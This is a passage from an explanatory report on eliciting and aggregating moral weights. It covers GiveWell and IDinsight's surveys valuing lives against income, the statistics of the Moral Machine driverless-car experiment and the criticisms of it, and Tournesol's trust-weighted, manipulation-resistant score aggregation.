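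| Treatment of never-switchers | Weight of a child's death, in doublings |
|---|---|
| Drop them and take the median of the rest | 105 or less |
| Keep everyone and take the median | Between 105 and 35,000 |
| Cap every answer at $1 million and take the mean | At least 1,300 |
| Cap every answer at $10 million and take the mean | At least 13,000 |

Dropping the never-switchers removes the people who value lives most, as dropping "no number" answers did in the animal surveys. Capping assigns them a figure that none of them gave, and raising the cap tenfold can make the mean up to ten times as large. The median of all respondents avoids both problems only if never-switchers are a minority. They made up 24% of respondents in Kenya and 52% in Ghana, so the median Ghanaian respondent would not switch at any price on offer.

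IDinsight's statistical model still produced estimates of $200,877 per life in Ghana and $14,499 in Kenya, or about 702 and 51 doublings. In GiveWell's $10,000 example, malaria treatment ranks first under the Ghanaian weight and clubfoot treatment ranks first under the Kenyan weight. But the standard errors were about $1.35 million and $67,000, several times the estimates, so the data can't show that the two countries really differ this much.

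How analysts should treat the never-switchers depends on why they refuse to switch. Some told interviewers that life is sacred and that nobody can compare it with cash. If they meant it, they hold a moral rule that no finite weight can express. Someone may believe that a donor must not let a child die in order to raise other people's incomes, yet have no view about how much good the money would do. An analyst would misread that belief by recording it as a weight of 35,000 or by discarding it as an error.

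Alternatively, the survey may have failed to measure what these people would really choose. A respondent may worry about seeming callous to the interviewer, be unable to picture 10,000 families receiving money, or reject the premise that a donor can't do both. Economists use the term "hypothetical bias" for the gap between what people say in imaginary choices and what they do in real ones. GiveWell notes that people in poor countries often pay little for preventive medicine, which seems at odds with the very high values in the survey. This evidence isn't conclusive either, because people who doubt that a medicine works won't pay much for it, however much they value their children's lives.

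Both explanations are probably true of some people. GiveWell thought that refusals at $10 million might be sincere but were "not helpful for resource allocation". That is a fair point about allocation, because a funder who took the refusals literally could not spend anything on poverty while any life could still be saved.

### The 2025 pilots

GiveWell paid IDinsight to try again in 2025, with a grant of about $299,000. After small qualitative pilots in Homa Bay, Kenya, IDinsight ran larger ones in Machakos, also in Kenya, and in Bahraich in northern India. It tested several ways to get more realistic answers:

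- **Checks on understanding.** In a "teach-back", respondents explained the question to the surveyor in their own words. They also rated how certain they were of their answers.
- **Cheap talk and time to think.** A cheap-talk script warns people that imaginary choices tend to produce unrealistic answers and asks them to answer as if the choice were real. Other respondents got extra time before answering.
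- **Inferred valuation.** Respondents predicted what other people would choose and could earn a reward. The idea is that people have less reason to make somebody else look generous.
- **The Bayesian Truth Serum.** This is a scoring rule, devised by Drazen Prelec, that rewards honest answers even when nobody can check them.

Under the Bayesian Truth Serum, respondents give their own answer and predict how many others will give each answer. They earn points if their answer is more common than people predicted. Suppose respondents predict on average that 20% will refuse to trade a life for cash, and 30% do refuse. Each person who refuses then scores ln(30/20), or 0.41 points, and each person willing to trade scores ln(70/80), or −0.13. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

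This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who really would refuse expects refusals to be more common than other people predict, so saying so also gives them the best expected score, provided that everyone else answers honestly. The method is demanding because respondents must predict percentages and trust a formula that few of them could check. It also can't correct honest mistakes, since someone who wrongly believes that no amount of cash would sway them gets the same score as someone who is right.

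None of these techniques made people's answers more consistent than in 2019. About a quarter of the Kenyan respondents still never switched, almost the same share as six years earlier. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* reports that many of them cited moral commitments as the reason. It also lists the Bayesian Truth Serum among the methods the pilots helped rule out in poor countries.

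The pilots were small. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* describes a plan for 100 participants in each of the two larger ones. With a sample of that size, a share of one quarter has a 95% interval of roughly 17% to 33%, so if a technique led a few never-switchers to name a number, the effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

When IDinsight set cash against reducing anaemia in children, a large share of respondents again refused to name any number of transfers. Nearly everyone refused when it set cash against access to family planning for a young woman who wasn't yet pregnant. Nobody dies in either question, so the sanctity of life can't explain these refusals. Perhaps respondents think of contraception as a right, or perhaps this kind of question leads people to defend whichever option sounds more important. Either way, a refusal in the original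 experiment is weaker evidence than it first appeared that the respondent believes life is beyond price.

IDinsight recommended keeping the 2019 contingent valuation method for valuing lives and income. It found a version with guided visualisation promising for family planning, though some people still based their answers on market prices they knew. It also suggested letting people deliberate in groups.

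It defends contingent valuation partly because the Kenyan results matched those of 2019. The match shows that the method is repeatable, but both surveys could share the same errors. Asking what people would pay also hides refusals to put a price on a life more than it resolves them. Nobody can offer more money than they have, so even someone who thinks a child's life is priceless has to give a finite answer. In 2019 some respondents based their answers only on their available income, even though they were offered instalments.

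### Whose answers should count

IDinsight sees the choice of respondents as a question of power and argues that people in poverty should shape how donors spend money on them. It also suggests that GiveWell may be among the world's most democratic private foundations. The argument for including people in poverty is strongest where the weights depend on experience. For example, someone who lives on less than a dollar a day knows better than a donor in California what doubling that income would do.

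Experience helps less with the question never-switchers raise, which is whether one may ever trade a life for money. A donor who wants to create as much wellbeing as possible might be dismayed to learn that her money is allocated by a rule about the sanctity of life that she rejects. GiveWell accepts that how far to defer to respondents depends on what one thinks wellbeing is and whether one shares their moral reasons. Donors should know what their money will buy, but the fact that it is theirs gives them a right to choose a charity more than any special insight into the value of a newborn's life.

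GiveWell's staff still decide the weights. They set the weight of a death below the survey's main estimates and chose how much to rely on donors. In GiveWell's *Expanding Our Search for Cost-Effective Ways to Reduce Poverty*, its chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, says that these are philosophical questions and that he doesn't think GiveWell is particularly well placed to find the true answers. If so, it makes sense to let people apply their own weights. GiveWell publishes a spreadsheet that recalculates its top charities' results for anyone who enters a different value for income.

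### What GiveWell has done since

GiveWell still values saving a life at about 100 doublings of income for most grants. GiveWell (2025) announced that it would use a value of only about 50 doublings for programmes that raise incomes, because some donors, staff and recipients value income more highly than its standard weights imply. It set aside up to $10 million for the first year, less than 3% of the $397 million it had directed in 2024.

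Reserving some money for a minority view lets that view decide at least a few grants, which averaging may not do. If GiveWell had moved its single ratio from 100 to, say, 90, most income programmes would still have fallen below its funding bar, and the people who care most about income would have gained almost nothing.

GiveWell illustrates the effect of a different ratio using its benchmark, which is based on giving cash to very poor people. Doubling the value of income would lift an income programme from 6 times the benchmark to 12. That would put it level with a life-saving programme that had started at 10 times, which would also rise to 12 because healthier children earn more as adults.

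In *GiveDirectly — Pilots of Cash Transfer Program Variations, November 2025* (2025), GiveWell put GiveDirectly's standard programme at 3 to 4 times the benchmark, still below the bar of 6 for income programmes, and funded variations that might do better. By May 2026 the general bar was also 6 (GiveWell, 2026). Unless the bar for income programmes has fallen as well, it is no longer lower than the general one.

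It is less clear whether GiveWell will run a new survey. In January 2025, it estimated a 70% chance that it would decide by December to fund a full follow-up survey, but only a 15% chance that such a survey would change its ratio by more than half. IDinsight has since said that GiveWell is preparing to collect more data on preferences. But GiveWell's *How We're Searching for the Best Ways to Help in 2026* (2026) does not list a preference survey or a revision of the weights among the year's priorities, although it includes a two-year test of whether to fund more income programmes.

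A new survey would be easier to arrange now, because two research organisations, IDinsight and Innovations for Poverty Action, will run $6 million to $20 million of field surveys for GiveWell over three years (GiveWell, *Survey Delivery Units*, 2026). The projects already under way measure things like malnutrition, vaccination and mosquito net use.

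## The Moral Machine and its self-selected respondents

In June 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened the Moral Machine, a website where anyone could decide whom a driverless car should kill in an unavoidable crash. By December 2017, 2.3 million visitors had made almost 40 million of these decisions. GiveWell, by contrast, chose whom to ask, and its largest survey reached fewer than 2,000 people.

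### Thirteen crashes

In each dilemma in *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), a driverless car's brakes have failed. The car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Each group has one to five characters drawn from 20 types, including a baby in a pushchair, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Visitors make a forced choice between the two outcomes by clicking on the one they prefer.

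Visitors saw the dilemmas in sessions of 13. Two dilemmas tested each of six factors: humans or pets, more characters or fewer, young or old, fit or overweight, high or low social status, and women or men. The website varied three other factors at random: whether the car had to swerve to save a group, whether the group were passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The thirteenth dilemma was entirely random.

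At the end of a session, visitors saw how their priorities compared with other people's and could share the result with friends. This probably helped the site spread, and it eventually drew visitors from 233 countries and territories.

### What the reported effects mean

Awad and colleagues report an average marginal component effect for each factor, which is the change in the probability that visitors spare a group when one of its attributes changes, averaged over everything else that varies. For age, the effect is 0.49, so visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a young group than an old one. Because young groups always faced older ones, the two probabilities add up to 1, so about 74.5% of answers spared the younger group and 25.5% the older one.

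The three largest effects favour humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the old. The next largest favour pedestrians who cross legally, people of higher status, the fit, women, and pedestrians over passengers. The smallest effect, 0.06, favours staying on course and corresponds to a split of 53 to 47.

Like a Bradley–Terry strength, an effect of 0.49 measures how often people gave an answer, not how much more a young life counts, so these effects are not moral weights. It also doesn't show that most visitors think age should matter. Visitors would save the young 74.5% of the time if each of them favoured the young about three times out of four, but also if 49% always saved the young and the other 51% ignored age and saved them half the time.

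The size of an effect also depends on the mix of dilemmas. Suppose half of the age dilemmas had set two young groups or two old groups against each other. A group's chance of survival in those dilemmas would be 50% whatever its age. The young would then survive 62% of the time overall and the old 38%, so the effect would fall to about 0.25 even if everyone's preferences stayed the same. Awad and colleagues expected such dilemmas to halve five of the nine effects, including those for age and species, but not the effect for the number of lives. Saving more lives would then become the largest effect, ahead of saving humans over pets.

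The results for single characters are even harder to read as weights. The probability that visitors spared a lone character was 0.15 higher for a girl than for an adult, and 0.16 lower for a cat than for an adult. Read as weights, these figures put a girl about as far above an adult as an adult is above a cat. This is probably because they come from the random dilemmas, where a lone character often faced a larger group. If a lone adult was usually not spared, replacing the adult with a cat could not lower the probability much further.

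To learn how many elderly people count as much as one child, researchers would need dilemmas with different numbers of people on each side. The age dilemmas always had equal numbers, so only the random dilemmas, which made up 1 in 13, could be used for this.

An average effect can even point the opposite way from the majority's preference, as Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) show in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*. For example, suppose two people save whichever group is crossing legally, and save the old if the groups don't differ in legality. A third person always saves the young. Each person faces three dilemmas, one where only the young cross legally, one where only the old do, and one where legality doesn't differ. The first two people each save the young once, and the third does so all three times. Five of the nine answers then favour the young,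 an effect of 0.11, although two of the three people would save the old if the groups differed only in age.

Kirk Bansak and colleagues see this as a strength. They show that the average effect combines the direction and intensity of people's preferences, according to a generalized Borda count. In the example, age matters more to the third person than to the other two, and the effect reflects that. This is a reasonable way to combine preferences, but a newspaper reader told that "people prefer to save the young" will probably think that most people do.

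### Three groups of countries

Awad and colleagues also calculated the nine effects separately for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They rescaled the effects so that each factor varied equally across countries, then grouped countries with similar results. Three clusters emerged:

- **Western:** North America and much of Europe.
- **Eastern:** many Asian and Islamic countries, including Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The preferences for the young and for people of higher status were weaker here.
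- **Southern:** Latin America, France and some places with French influence. Those two preferences were stronger here, as were the preferences for women and the fit, while the preference for humans over pets was weaker.

The rescaling makes these differences look larger than they are. In the researchers' plot of all 130 countries, the effect of age was between roughly 0.3 and 0.7. An effect of 0.3 means that 65% of answers spared the young, so all the clusters favour the young, but to different degrees.

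The clusters broadly match an established map of cultural values. Visitors from countries with more economic inequality treated characters of high and low status less equally, and visitors from countries with a weaker rule of law were more tolerant of jaywalkers. Awad and colleagues take these patterns as a sign that the data are reliable even though respondents selected themselves. The patterns suggest that the answers aren't random clicks, but as with the Facebook vaccine survey, comparisons between places could be sound even if every country's figures are wrong in the same direction.

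### Who took part

The standard error for the effect of age is only 0.0008, but, as Meng's identity shows, a standard error does not account for who chose to take part. Rahwan (2018), in *Reporting Summary*, calls the sample self-selected and gives demographic information for only about 586,000 of the 2.3 million users. Of those 586,000, 27% were women, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties.

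Awad and colleagues checked whether self-selection affected the results by post-stratifying the US respondents who had filled in the optional survey. They sorted these respondents into 300 cells by age, gender, income and education, and compared the cells with census data covering 15 million people. They dropped the 20 cells with no respondents, which held less than 4% of the census sample, then reweighted the rest to match the census and recalculated the effects. Only the preference for pedestrians over passengers changed noticeably, and the five largest effects kept their order.

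This offers limited reassurance, because reweighting can change a result only if the groups give different answers, and on this website their answers hardly differed. In the researchers' analysis of all the survey's respondents, no demographic trait shifted the chance of choosing the more popular option by as much as 0.1. If men and women differed by 0.1, raising the share of women from 27% to 50% would change the overall figure by only 0.023.

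Like any reweighting, the check could not test whether visitors resemble people in the same demographic cell who didn't take part, and who may have stayed away because they think it wrong to choose between lives by age or status. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that the check would also need repeating in the other 129 countries. They found that survey-takers' answers were similar to those in the full dataset, which reduces the concern about missing demographic data but doesn't show how people who never visited the site would have answered.

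They therefore treat the sample as roughly representative of people who are interested in driverless cars and likely to buy them first. That population is sensible for studying who will buy the cars. It is a strange choice for deciding whom the cars should hit, because pedestrians with no interest in driverless cars can also be killed by them.

### A vote among copies of one person

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used the website's data to build a system that can choose an outcome for any such crash. They had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people. The system works in four steps:

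1. **Collect comparisons** from each person.
2. **Fit a Thurstone model to each person.** The model describes each group of potential victims by 23 features, such as the number of girls or whether the group is crossing legally. Each feature gets a weight, and the weighted features add up to the outcome's average value for that person.
3. **Average the weights** across all the people, which gives one summary model.
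4. **Hold a vote.** The summary model predicts how often each ranking of the available outcomes would occur. The system treats these frequencies as the shares of an electorate and applies a voting rule.

This comes much closer to moral weights than the average effects do. For example, if each girl killed lowered an outcome's value by 3 and each elderly man killed lowered it by 1, one girl would count as much as three elderly men. The scale also has a meaningful zero, because an outcome in which nobody dies loses no value.

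In the earlier colour example, the Borda count and the Copeland rule chose different winners. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that this can't happen in step 4. The option with the highest average value in the summary model always wins, or ties for first place, under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike (neutrality), and never makes an option lose because it moved up in someone's ranking (monotonicity). Most familiar rules meet these conditions, including Borda and Copeland.

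The proof compares pairs of rankings that are identical except that A and B have swapped places. If A has the higher average value, then in every pair the ranking with A above B is at least as common among the simulated voters as the one with B above A. A neutral and monotonic rule therefore cannot choose B without also choosing A.

But the rules agree only because step 3 has already averaged away the disagreement between people. The "voters" in step 4 are copies of one average person, differing only by random noise. Suppose that 60 people value A above B by 2 units, and 40 value B above A by 4 units. The average puts B ahead by (40 × 4 − 60 × 2)/100, or 0.4. With the amount of noise the system assumes, 66% of the simulated voters prefer B, so B wins under any of these rules. If the votes had come from the 100 people's own models instead, A would have won by about 59 to 41.

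Because each person's answers are scaled by their own inconsistency, someone who always gives the same answer has more influence on the average than someone who wavers, even if they have no more at stake. This weakens the argument that averaging is fairer here because it takes account of how strongly the minority feels.

The individual models also rest on very little data. Each has 23 weights, but the dataset contains only 14 comparisons per person on average. A model with 23 weights can usually reproduce 14 answers perfectly. As with unanimous pairs, the best-fitting weights are then infinite unless something other than the answers limits them. In a simulation with only 10 features, models fitted to 30 comparisons per person led to the right choice 84.3% of the time, and models fitted to 100 did so 92.4% of the time.

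Noothigattu and colleagues could not run this test on the real data, because nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have chosen in other dilemmas. They instead tested the averaging step and found that it rarely changed the outcome. The summary model's winner matched that of a Borda count of the individual models in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. This comparison can't show whether the individual models were correct.

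A more recent study, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), keeps only people who gave between 100 and 500 responses. This makes each person's weights more reliable, but it also makes the sample more unusual, because someone has to play almost eight sessions of the Moral Machine to give 100 responses.

Feffer and Heidari (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine how averaging affects minorities. They consider a population of two groups, each with members who agree with one another, and measure the fraction of disagreements between the groups in which the averaged result matches the minority's preference. Even if everyone answers honestly, this fraction is smaller than the minority's share of the population, and it shrinks further as the groups' values diverge.

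A simple case with two features shows why. Each group's weights can be drawn as an arrow. Suppose the two arrows are equally long and 30% of people belong to the minority. The average arrow then lies between the two but closer to the majority's. If the groups' arrows are at right angles and the dilemmas point evenly in all directions, the minority wins about 26% of disputes. If the angle is 150 degrees, it wins about 12%.

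The minority does even worse when people exaggerate to get their way. Sometimes no stable outcome exists, and whenever one does, the majority wins every dispute. In the earlier example, the 40 won only because their weights were twice as large as the majority's, so averaging protects a minority only if the majority answers less emphatically.

### The missing third answer

The Moral Machine asked visitors whom a self-driving car should kill, without letting them answer that the car should ignore the differences between the groups. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this makes people look more discriminatory than they are. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain eight general questions, such as whether cars should save men or women. A randomly chosen half of the sample had to choose one of the two groups. The others could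 also answer that the car should treat both groups equally.

The forced answers closely matched the website's results. When people had to choose by gender, 87.7% saved women, but when they could answer "treat equally", 97.9% did. That was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more lives or fewer. Like the extra weekly drink in the kidney experiments, gender seems to matter mainly when people have to choose.

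Bigman and Gray also asked 993 people which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One based its decisions only on features of the situation, such as the number of lives, while the other also considered age, gender and status. Nearly 90% chose the first. Bigman and Gray point out that a website that forced people to choose between black and white pedestrians might well find a racial preference, but that this would not mean people want racist cars.

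In a reply published alongside the criticism, Awad and colleagues objected that the first two answers mentioned killing, but "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally" did not. The same policy would sound much worse if described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. In a second study, Bigman and Gray had used a more neutral wording, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. With that wording, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions, though 92.6% still chose it for gender.

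Awad and colleagues also argued that visitors who wanted the car to ignore age could have ignored it themselves, and that the effect of age would have disappeared if millions had done so. It would have disappeared if nearly everyone had ignored age, but the calculation above shows that an effect of 0.49 is compatible with a small majority ignoring it.

Their better evidence comes from previously unpublished data. After a session, visitors could set a slider for each of the nine factors, with the midpoint meaning no preference. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the midpoint was the most common position for gender, fitness, pedestrians versus passengers, and staying on course versus swerving. It was also the most common position for social status, although the same people's choices had favoured characters of higher status. For age, legal crossing, species and the number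 of lives, most people kept a clear preference.

The sliders avoid the loaded wording, but each one started at the website's estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the choices they had just made. Anyone who left a slider there confirmed the estimate by default. The pattern was similar when Awad and colleagues counted only the sliders that people had moved, but the starting point could still have influenced where people stopped. These visitors had also chosen to visit the website and then to stay for more questions.

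The two sides agree more than the exchange suggests. Both found that people want cars to ignore gender, fitness and status when given that option. The neutral wording brought Bigman and Gray's results on legal crossing closer to the website's, with 53.1% preferring to save people who obey the law. The main remaining disagreement is about age.

In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman call "equal" too vague. If a car kills a woman because she happened to be in its path, she and the man it could have hit did not have equal chances. But the decision was impartial, because her gender played no part in it. Impartiality only rules out certain reasons, so a car also needs a rule for what to do.

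Researchers asked 102 people nine questions in which the third answer was an impartial rule: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. People chose the impartial answer 68% of the time. Staying on course was the most popular rule (76%), followed by random choice (67%) and alternation (61%). The type of victim made a bigger difference than the rule, and the impartial answer did not get a majority when the choice was between a child and an elderly person.

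| Third answer | Chose it for gender | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both equally (Bigman and Gray, first study) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Ignore personal features (Bigman and Gray, second study) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Follow a specific impartial rule (Paulo and colleagues) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

Support for impartiality about age falls as the third answer becomes more explicit about who dies. Wording may not explain the whole trend, because the samples also differ and the last figure, from 102 people, could be off by almost ten points either way. Still, the claim that most people want equal treatment seems well supported for gender but doubtful for age. Some people who chose staying on course may have disliked swerving into someone, without caring much about impartiality.

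For moral weights, the exact percentages matter less than whether respondents are judging a loss or choosing a rule for a machine. Someone can believe that a child's death is a greater loss than an old person's and still think that a car should not choose its victims by age. They would express the first belief when forced to choose, and the second when allowed to answer "treat equally". So Bigman and Gray's results are strong evidence against programming cars according to the website's averages, but much weaker evidence that people value all deaths equally.

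Researchers now use those averages to assess AI. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) tests each language model on up to 10,000 of these dilemmas and measures how far its nine effects are from the human ones. A model that ignored age would be at least 0.49 away from the human averages. It would count as less aligned with people for ignoring age, even though most of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted a car to do so.

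### From preference to policy

Even a perfect survey would not explain why public opinion should decide whom a car kills. In *The Immoral Machine*, the philosopher John Harris (2019) accuses the project of "breathtakingly reckless assumptions" about morality and the law. He reconstructs its argument in four steps and rejects all of them. First, researchers find out what the public prefers. Second, they use the apparent agreement to persuade buyers and manufacturers that the cars have the best solutions. Third, the agreement supposedly makes these solutions morally acceptable. Fourth, this supposedly gives permission to program cars to sacrifice people outside them.

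The third step is the weakest. If most people in a town would rather a car hit a homeless man than an executive, that is a fact about their preferences, and it doesn't give anyone the right to kill the homeless man. This is true no matter how many people answer or how representative they are.

It is less clear that Awad and colleagues make this argument. They write that public preferences should not necessarily be "the primary arbiter of ethical policy", and that policymakers should not treat the Moral Machine data as the final word. They discuss the German ethics commission on automated driving, which in 2017 ruled out any distinction by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues don't say that the commission was wrong, but they warn that a government following its rule will have to explain itself when a car kills a child to spare an older person. A government could find that warning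 useful even if public opinion has no moral authority.

Harris's objection applies more directly to the system of Noothigattu and colleagues, in which the aggregated preferences do make the decision. They limit it to crashes where technical ways of avoiding the dilemma have failed and the law doesn't settle what to do, and they hope to add ethical principles later. Until then, in the absence of agreed principles, the system relies on what society would choose, but "society" here means the people who visited one website. An election can give a disputed decision some authority because everyone affected had the right to vote, whereas most of the people such a car might hit had never heard of the website.

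## Platforms that rescale contributors and limit manipulation

Averaging people's scores works well only if everyone uses the same scale and nobody cheats, and an open website can't guarantee either. Tournesol, a website run by a Swiss association, is the most complete working attempt to deal with both problems. Its volunteers compare YouTube videos by how much each should be recommended. The resulting scores are not moral weights, but a site where people compared harms in the same way would face the same problems.

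By September 2024, more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons of 35,000 videos. That is about 19 per user, so two random contributors have probably seen few, if any, of the same videos. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes the six steps the site uses to turn these comparisons into scores: measuring trust, assigning voting rights, scoring each contributor's videos, rescaling the contributors, combining their scores, and converting the results to a range from −100 to 100.

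### Trust and voting rights

Anyone can open a Tournesol account, so one person could open many. Tournesol therefore gives full trust, a value of 1, to users with an email address from an organisation that doesn't give addresses to just anyone, such as the World Health Organization. A Proton Mail address doesn't qualify.

Trusted users can vouch for others. Each vouch passes on the voucher's trust multiplied by 0.8/(5 + the number of people they vouch for). A verified user who vouches for one friend gives that friend a trust of 0.13. One who vouches for 100 fake accounts gives each 0.008, or 0.76 in total. Those accounts can vouch for more fake accounts, but Hoang and colleagues prove that the total trust one person creates this way is at most four times their own.

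Users without any trust still get some voting weight. For each video, the site adds up the trust of everyone who compared it, takes 10% of the total and adds 2. Less trusted users share that number of extra votes. Suppose ten verified users and 100 unknown accounts compare the same video. The unknown accounts share 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3 votes, so each gets 0.03 of a vote. If there were only three unknown accounts, each would get a full vote.

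This works well against fake accounts, whose combined vote hardly depends on their number, but much less well against real people who coordinate. Thirty verified members of a campaign have thirty full votes, and the formula treats them the same as thirty strangers who happen to agree.

Contributors can also compare videos privately, for example if they fear their employer's reaction, but a private comparison counts half as much as a public one because outsiders can't audit it. On a site about moral weights, this rule would halve the influence of people who keep their unpopular views private.

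### From slider to score

Contributors answer with a slider from −10 to 10. The site fits a separate scale to each person's answers using the generalised Bradley–Terry model of Fageot and colleagues. Under this model, favouring a video more strongly in a comparison never lowers its score.

Tournesol assumes that when two videos are equally good, every slider position is equally likely, so slider positions are not proportional to gaps between scores. A position of 3.1 corresponds to a gap of 1, 6.7 to a gap of 3, and 9 to a gap of 10. At the end of the slider, the gap would be infinite without the prior, as it would be with unanimous answers. With Tournesol's prior, someone who makes a single comparison and pushes the slider all the way gets a gap of 10 between the two videos.

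The site also estimates how uncertain each score is, and gives uncertain scores less influence later on.

### Finding a common scale

The next step adapts Mehestan, a method from *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) that allows each person's scores to have their own zero and unit. If everyone scored every item, it would be enough to stretch each person's scores to run from 0 to 1. This fails when people score different items, because one person's worst item may be a migraine and another's may be blindness, and both would get the same score.

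Suppose three people score how bad some conditions are. They agree completely, but each uses a different scale and leaves out one condition.

| | Migraine | Broken arm | Deafness | Blindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 0 | 1 | 3 | – |
| Emil | – | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Farah | 50 | – | 80 | 90 |
| Plain average | 25 | 0.5 | 29 | 48 |
| Average after stretching each to 0–1 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Average after rescaling by shared items | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

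The plain average puts the migraine far above the broken arm, although Dina, the only person who scored both, thinks the arm is worse. Stretching happens to get the order right but distorts the distances.

We can put everyone on Dina's scale by using the conditions they share with her. Dina and Emil both scored the broken arm and deafness. The gap between the two conditions is 2 for Dina and 4 for Emil, so we halve Emil's scores to get 0, 2 and 3. They are then 1 lower than Dina's on both shared conditions, so we add 1 to get 1, 3 and 4. Farah shares the migraine and deafness with Dina. Her gap is ten times Dina's, so we divide her scores by 10, then subtract 5 to match Dina's, which gives 0, 3 and 4. All three now agree on the conditions they share, and blindness has a place on Dina's scale even though she never scored it.

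Mehestan scales each contributor against other contributors rather than a single reference person like Dina. Each contributor gets a suggested multiplier, and then a suggested shift, from everyone who scored at least two of the same items, provided each of them gave those items different scores. The method combines these suggestions in a way that limits how much any one person can affect the result. Tournesol found this too slow, and many of its users too inactive, so it uses up to 100 of its most active trusted contributors, about 1% of users, as the reference group. It fits everyone else to them, so the unit depends on how this group scores.

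Rescaling assumes that people whose gaps differ in size differ in how they use the scale rather than in what they value. That is sensible when the difference comes from slider habits. But if Farah had meant that all of these conditions are ten times as bad as Dina thinks, rescaling would have erased her view. Overlapping items can't show whether she meant that or just used the slider differently.

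Comparisons don't supply a meaningful zero. Tournesol's contributors mostly compare good videos, so the platform sets zero at the 15th percentile of rated videos, assuming that 15% of them are worse than a random YouTube video. A similar choice on a scale of moral weights would decide how many of the listed outcomes have no positive value.

Ratings of single items could help. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item on the boundary between favourable and unfavourable, and estimates that item's position from the answers. In the paper's simulations, a mix of ratings and comparisons worked better than either alone for the same effort when the order of the top items mattered most and the comparisons focused on those items. Researchers surveying people about outcomes could likewise ask whether each one is bad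 at all, though people may draw that line in different places.

### A limit on each person's influence

If only one person has scored an item, the median is whatever that person says. More honest contributors elsewhere on the site can't help, so Allouah and colleagues wanted a rule under which no individual can move any item's score by more than a set amount, *L*. They replace the median with the value *z* that minimizes

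*z*²/(2*L*) + the sum of |*z* − score| over everyone who scored the item

Without the first term, this would be the ordinary median. The first term pulls the result towards zero, and the further the result is from zero, the stronger the pull. Each person can move the result at most *L* further from zero, however extreme their score. When *n* people give an item the same positive score, the result is the smaller of *n* × *L* and that score.

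Tournesol sets *L* at 0.1. With that limit, the rescaled scores of Dina, Emil and Farah give:

| | Migraine | Broken arm | Deafness | Blindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled score | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| People who scored it | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Result with a limit of 0.1 each | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Blindness now ties with a broken arm and ranks below deafness, although everyone who compared blindness with deafness thought blindness was worse. With so few people, a condition's result depends mostly on how many of them scored it. Even if everyone scored blindness at 4, it would take 40 people to bring its result up to 4.

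Allouah and colleagues prove that Mehestan recovers a view that everyone shares, up to the choice of zero and unit, if every two people have enough items in common and the number of people who score each item exceeds

(8/*L*) × (largest gap between items / smallest gap)²

In this example, the formula gives 80 × 4², or 1,280 people per condition. Fewer may be enough in practice, since this is the number needed for a guarantee. But moral weights can span a huge range. If the largest gap were 1,000 times the smallest, the guarantee would require 80 million people per item. Using logarithms of the weights would shrink the range but exclude any outcome with no value.

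The limit restricts a small group of honest contributors as much as a small group of cheats. On Tournesol's display, which turns a score *x* into 100*x*/√(1 + *x*²), three contributors can bring a video to at most 29 out of 100, while thirty can bring it to 95. If only three people on a site for moral weights had looked into how farmed fish die, their unanimous answer would have little effect on the result. Raising *L* would give them more influence, but it would do the same for three dishonest contributors.

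The site doesn't recommend videos that score below 20. Two contributors can raise a video's score to at most 19.6, so Hoang and colleagues note that a recommendation takes at least three. Fake accounts face the same limit on a video that no trusted user has compared, because unknown accounts together get only two votes there. With one verified accomplice, they could raise the score to about 30.

Real scores can be lower than these upper limits because Tournesol aims for roughly the 20th percentile of contributors' scores instead of the median. It does this to favour videos that almost everyone likes over those that half love and half hate. Hoang and colleagues tried percentiles from the 10th to the 80th on 484 widely compared videos. The videos that fell furthest in the ranking were political or about polarising topics such as eating meat.

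That may be a good policy for recommendations, where showing people one more uncontroversial video does little harm, but it would be a bad one for moral weights. If 30% of contributors thought that a hen's suffering didn't matter, a 20th-percentile rule would give it a weight of zero, whatever the other 70% thought.

The display also compresses high scores, showing 3 and 6 as 95 and 99. A funder therefore could not use the published numbers as weights even if the underlying scores had a meaningful zero.

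### Tests on simulated and real contributors

Allouah and colleagues tested Mehestan on 150 simulated voters and 300 items. All honest voters had the same underlying values but expressed them on different scales. Half of them skipped the best items, and the other half skipped the worst. A plain median failed to recover the true scores. Mehestan recovered them well once voters scored enough items. When voters scored very few, Mehestan did worse than rescaling each voter's scores to run from 0 to 1, because too few voters had items in common. Setting *L* to 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest and made the results much more robust against voters who gave random scores.

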